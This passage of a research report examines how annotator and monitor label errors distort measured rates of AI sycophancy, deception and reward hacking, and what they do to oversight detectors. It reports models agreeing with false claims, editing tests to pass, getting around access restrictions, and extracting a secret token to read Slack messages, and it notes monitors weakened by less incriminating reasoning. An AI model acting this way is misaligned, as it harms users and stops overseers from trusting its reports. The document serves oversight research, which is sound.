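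Labeling stance separately from quality would reveal some misreadings. If annotators recorded whether the user's claim was true, whether each response endorsed it, and which response was better, developers could count how often annotators preferred a response that endorsed a false claim to one that corrected it. But endorsement is hard to label reliably. When two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses for *What Users Cannot See* (2026), weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user and 0.69 for reframing the problem, but only 0.40 for endorsing the user's view (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). No study has shown that training a reward model with separate stance labels produces a less sycophantic chatbot.

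Helping annotators with the facts is more promising where a claim can be checked. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools matched human-verified preference labels 76% to 81% of the time, compared with 84% to 93% for a process that combined people, language models and similar past examples. The verified labels may have come from a process like the second one, which would favour it.

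Rubrics, or written grading criteria, can make a model more or less sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM judge reward a small model according to rubrics that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved sycophancy both up and down. The result is a reason to be cautious about vague instructions to be supportive. The experiment didn't test whether a rubric that explicitly protects polite corrections would help human annotators.

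The most direct remedy is to subtract points when a response agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with systematic errors, that penalty is 0.32, which would bring the model's rate of agreeing with the mistake from 56% back to 20%. They did not test their penalty on a real model, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

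The penalty depends on a detector that can recognise agreement, which developers would have to train or check with stance labels. Suppose the detector misses half of the agreeing responses, perhaps because annotators labelled implied endorsement as *neutral*. Those responses would keep their inflated reward, and the model would still agree with the mistake 43% of the time. Even a penalty large enough to eliminate every response the detector caught would leave the rate at 39%.

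## What do label errors do to oversight?

Errors in human labels usually make differences between AI models look smaller than they are, and they can make a detector of misbehaviour look better or worse than it is. People agree closely about what an AI agent visibly did, but less about whether its user had allowed it or whether the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning what influenced it.

Oversight labels are human judgments that researchers use to build or test systems that monitor AI models. Many of these labels depend on comparing two things. To decide whether an agent's action stayed within its instruction, an annotator has to check the action against the instruction, because the user may have wanted the agent to delete a file. Labels for the reasoning that many models write out before they answer also require a comparison. Researchers sometimes plant a hint in the question, such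 as a professor's opinion, to see whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Other labels record whether a response endorses a harmful request or only discusses it, which is hard to judge for the same reason that quotation is hard to judge in conversations between people.

### Measured rates

When researchers use human labels to measure how often a model misbehaves, the rate they get depends on the labels' sensitivity (the share of real cases that annotators mark) and false-positive rate (the share of other cases that they mark by mistake).

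observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

The annotators in the earlier error model caught half the real cases and wrongly marked 5% of the rest. With such labels, a true misbehaviour rate of 10% appears as 9.5% (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05), and a true rate of 20% appears as 14%, so when misbehaviour doubles, the measured rate rises by only about half. In general, the difference between two true rates is multiplied by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, here 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives the same result for a classification problem in drug discovery.

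The 9.5% looks accurate only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. As before, nearly half of the marked responses would be mistakes.

Label errors can create a false difference between two models if they are more common for one model than for the other. Errors that are equally common for both can hide a real difference but can't create one. For example, if two models both misbehave in 10% of cases, and annotators catch 70% of one model's misbehavior and 30% of the other's while wrongly flagging 5% of each model's remaining cases, the measured rates are 11.5% and 7.5%. The second model would seem to misbehave about a third less often.

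For rare behaviour, false positives matter most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 is a real case and one in 1,000 of the others is wrongly marked, about half of the marked items are false positives.

AI developers now publish rates lower than that. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with two models. An automated monitor flagged 34 responses from GPT-6 Astra as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 from GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The formula applies to monitors as well as people. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless responses, about 27 of each model's flags would be false. That would leave seven real cases for Astra and 46 for Sol, a reduction of 85% instead of the reported 53%.

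The true reduction could also be smaller than 53% if the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. This is plausible because the monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and the card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information.

### Correcting a measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges:

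true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the second example, (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.45 recovers the true 20%.

To use the correction, researchers need a calibration set of items whose correct labels they know, with enough real cases to estimate sensitivity and enough other items to estimate the false-positive rate. Small errors in these estimates can change the corrected figure substantially. With 100 known non-cases, an estimated false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Using a rate of 3% would correct the observed 9.5% to about 14%, while using 7% would correct it to about 6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity is not much higher than the false-positive rate, because it divides by the difference between the two.

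The error rates must also hold for the new data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its calibration set included no pairs of human reviewers, so applying the correction to them relied on what the paper calls "a plausible but untested assumption". Researchers make a similar assumption if they measure a monitor's error rates on one AI model and use them to correct the results for that model's successor.

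If a judge misses most cases and measures a failure rate of zero, no correction can make that estimate reliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure in a transaction agent and reported no failures in one dataset. A judge that catches one in five real cases and never raises a false alarm will find nothing in 100 conversations more than a third of the time, even when 5% of conversations contain a failure.

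The known answers usually come from people too. If the experts who label the calibration set overlook implied endorsement, the corrected rate is the one they would have found, which is still too low.

### Testing a detector

Label errors also limit how well a detector can appear to perform. Imagine a perfect detector that flags all 100 real cases among 1,000 responses and nothing else. Researchers score it against one annotator from the error model, who marked 50 of the real cases and 45 others. Only half of the detector's flags match a mark, and it seems to miss 45 of the annotator's 95 marks. Its F1 score is

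2 × 50 ÷ (100 + 95) = 0.51

A researcher who saw that score of 0.51 would probably conclude that the detector was poor, even though a second annotator with the same error rates would score only 0.29 against the first. Better labels would raise the perfect detector's score to 0.66 if they came from a majority vote of five such annotators, and to 0.81 if they required only two of the five votes.

Label errors can also make a detector's score too high, because the detector can learn the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. A detector that reproduced the single annotator's labels exactly would score 1 but miss half the real cases.

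*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses a simple rule to show that a detector can often agree with annotators without responding to the features it is supposed to judge. The benchmark has 156 scenarios in which an AI agent might take an action, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The rule, which checked for certain phrases and risky words, matched the annotators' majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten AI models tested. The benchmark also includes 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature that should affect the decision, such as whether the agent can undo the action. The rule changed its decision in only nine of these pairs, while the models responded as intended in 46% to 71%. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the benchmark, so comparing its performance with the models' isn't fair.

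Conventions can differ widely even for a question that sounds simple, such as whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automated classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, all from cases where a planted hint had changed a model's answer. The share classified as acknowledging the hint was 74.4%, 82.6% or 69.7%, depending on the classifier.

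The classifiers differed most when the hint was somebody's opinion. One classifier, which combined keyword patterns with a panel of language models, found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of these cases, while a stricter LLM judge found one in 53.9%. In one of Young's examples, a model writes that a professor suggested B, then says that it also reached B after careful analysis. The keyword patterns count the mention as an acknowledgement. The stricter judge doesn't, because it distinguishes mentioning a view from endorsing it, and the model gives its own analysis as the reason for its answer.

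Both conventions are defensible, and Young had no human labels to compare them with. The choice between them moved one model from first place to seventh out of 12. A detector trained on labels that follow one convention would look much worse when tested on labels that follow the other, even if both sets applied their own conventions without error.

### How well do people agree?

Studies from 2026 report agreement ranging from near chance to almost perfect. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators judged whether a computer-using agent had met every item on a checklist. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), they judged whether each step such an agent took was aligned with its task. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), people read conversations in which one AI agent sought another's approval for a proposal.

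Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, trained models with flawed rewards, then asked whether the strategy that the flaw rewarded appeared in the models' reasoning. Other studies concern deception, including *DECOR* (2026), which covers 600 scenarios, and *Four Bridges* (2026) and *Lies We Can See* (2026), which are about agents playing games.

| Study | What people judged | Items | Agreement between people |
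|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | whether the agent completed the whole task | 30% of the runs by three agents | kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | whether a step was aligned, or how it was misaligned | 2,264 actions | Fleiss' kappa 0.84 |
| Pochampally | whether the agent should act without checking first | 156 scenarios | alpha 0.54 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | whether the agent made a threat | 53 conversations | kappa 0.39 |
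| | whether it refused an instruction | the same 53 | kappa 0.08 |
| Biddulph and Carroll | whether reasoning states an intent to use a planted hint | 15 | kappa 0.44 |
| | whether reasoning states an intent to agree with the user whatever the truth | 15 | kappa 0.33 |
| *DECOR* | whether reasoning is deceptive | 600 scenarios | kappa 0.87 |
| | whether the response is deceptive | the same 600 | kappa 0.84 |
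| *Four Bridges* | what kind of deception an agent used, if any | 24 runs | alpha 0.71 |
| *Lies We Can See* | which of 23 behaviours an agent showed at each step | 48 game logs | kappa 0.79 |

The score for refusals is low partly because it was unclear what counted as one. The question was whether the first agent refused an instruction it was given. Turning down a request from the other agent didn't count, but the automated scorer sometimes confused the two, for example when the first agent told the other "I will not revise it". The researchers examined 48 cases where annotators had rejected the scorer's label, and blamed the scorer for 12 and an ambiguous rubric for almost all the rest. The annotators were paid online workers, and most read only one conversation, so people with more practice might agree more often.

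Instruction-following labels look more reliable in *RubricEval* (2026), where people matched the benchmark's labels 85% of the time (kappa 0.70). But two annotators had first settled their differences by discussion, so these figures don't measure how well they agreed before talking.

Biddulph and Carroll's scores for reasoning are based on only 15 items in each setting. Their two annotators agreed on 12 of the 15 in both settings, and a single changed answer could have raised the kappa of 0.33 to 0.44. Kappa over all 120 items was 0.85, but that figure is a poor guide to the reliability of labels for reasoning because it includes easier judgments, such as whether a written instruction told a model to exploit the flaw.

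The difficulty is easier to see in borderline cases than in the scores. One model noted that the user believed the answer was A, wrote "so I need to make sure I understand why", and eventually answered A without ever saying that the user's belief was the reason. When the researchers replaced their LLM judge with a newer one, the two judges disagreed on 38.5% of the reasoning about whether to agree with users. The researchers estimate that, among the models that exploited the flaw most, the new judge would raise the share of reasoning labeled as stating the strategy from 45% to about 75%.

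*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports a similar split between one annotator and a monitor, which agreed on 88.3% of 120 cases (kappa 0.73). In most of the disputed cases, the monitor flagged influence where the annotator thought the model had noted a detail and then decided on the merits. The model's answer had shifted in all 120 cases, so the annotator may have described the reasoning correctly but been wrong about what caused the answer.

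Annotators agree about deception more than one might expect for a judgment about intent. The two annotators for *DECOR* were experts who worked from specific categories, such as inventing facts or omitting serious risks, which may have helped them agree. Even so, their kappa for responses fell to 0.55 in scenarios about education.

Some published agreement scores for labels of agent behaviour are probably too high. *AURA-Eval* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.74 and raw agreement of 77%, which implies chance agreement of only 11%. That is hard to explain unless the researchers pooled their three questions, each with its own set of labels, before calculating alpha. Pooling makes chance agreement look lower than it was for any one question, and so raises alpha. The researchers also dropped items with ambiguous context or several defensible labels.

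*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.92 for its deception monitor after excluding items that people had labelled *unclear*. On a larger sample, kappa between the monitor and three other language models ranged from 0.39 to 0.63. The paper states that it has no ground truth for these labels.

For the third kind of relational label, *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) has annotators judge whether a response gives substantial help with a deceptive request, even if it also expresses concern, rather than whether it endorses the request. This is a sensible choice for oversight because a model can condemn a request and still carry it out. Two researchers agreed on 90% of 50 responses. That would be a kappa of 0.80 if both labels were equally common, but only 0.44 if one label made up 90% of the answers.

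The alignment section of OpenAI's system card gives no human agreement figures, although several of its rates depend on relational judgments. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A person or a model had to judge which actions went against the spirit of the restriction. A gap that large would remain even with a fair amount of label error. The comparison of 34 flags with 73 is much more sensitive to such error, and readers would need the monitor's error rates to interpret it.

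### What can facts replace?

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by replacing a judgment with a recorded fact. If they plant a hint that points to a wrong answer, they can check whether the model gave that answer, as Biddulph and Carroll did. Comparing the model's answers with and without the hint, as Young did, gives better evidence that the hint changed the answer. Logs show which files an agent opened and which tools it used. *Inter-Agent Influence* used them to record whether one agent had actually penalized another, so no annotator had to decide.

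Written permissions can settle whether an agent was allowed to act. Pochampally gave three models explicit rules that determined the correct decision, so no human labels were needed. The models were right at least 97% of the time.

Even factual labels depend on a definition of what counts. *hacktrace* (2026) labels whether a model's code took a shortcut to pass its tests. An annotator who checked 305 examples agreed with 97% of the labels, for a kappa of 0.94. Five of the nine disagreements were about edits to the test file, which the dataset counted as shortcuts and the annotator didn't. Agreement on the exact type of shortcut was lower, at 78.5%. Similarly, annotators for *ATBench* (2026) matched the final label 80% to 88% of the time for the harm an agent caused, but only 60% to 72% of the time for how the agent had failed.

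Deciding whether reasoning acknowledges a hint still takes judgment, but annotators should at least be able to decide from the text. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) asks annotators whether the reasoning "faithfully reflects the model's internal reasoning process", which they cannot observe. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It is therefore safest to treat a label for acknowledgement as a record of what the model wrote.

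Annotators also have to judge what a user has implicitly permitted. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, a user asks an agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back, and the agent proposes to move a meeting. The models almost always treated such unrequested actions as off limits, but in 8 of 12 scenarios where the user had asked for something narrower, most annotators said the agent should go ahead. A detector trained on their labels would learn to let these actions pass. A developer who wants agents to stop and ask should write that rule down instead of leaving the decision to annotators.

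Annotators can often answer part of the question by checking a log. OpenAI describes a case where a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. An annotator can confirm from the log that the model took the token, and from the conversation that nobody explicitly allowed it. The annotator would then only have to decide whether the request to debug the notifications implied permission to use the token.
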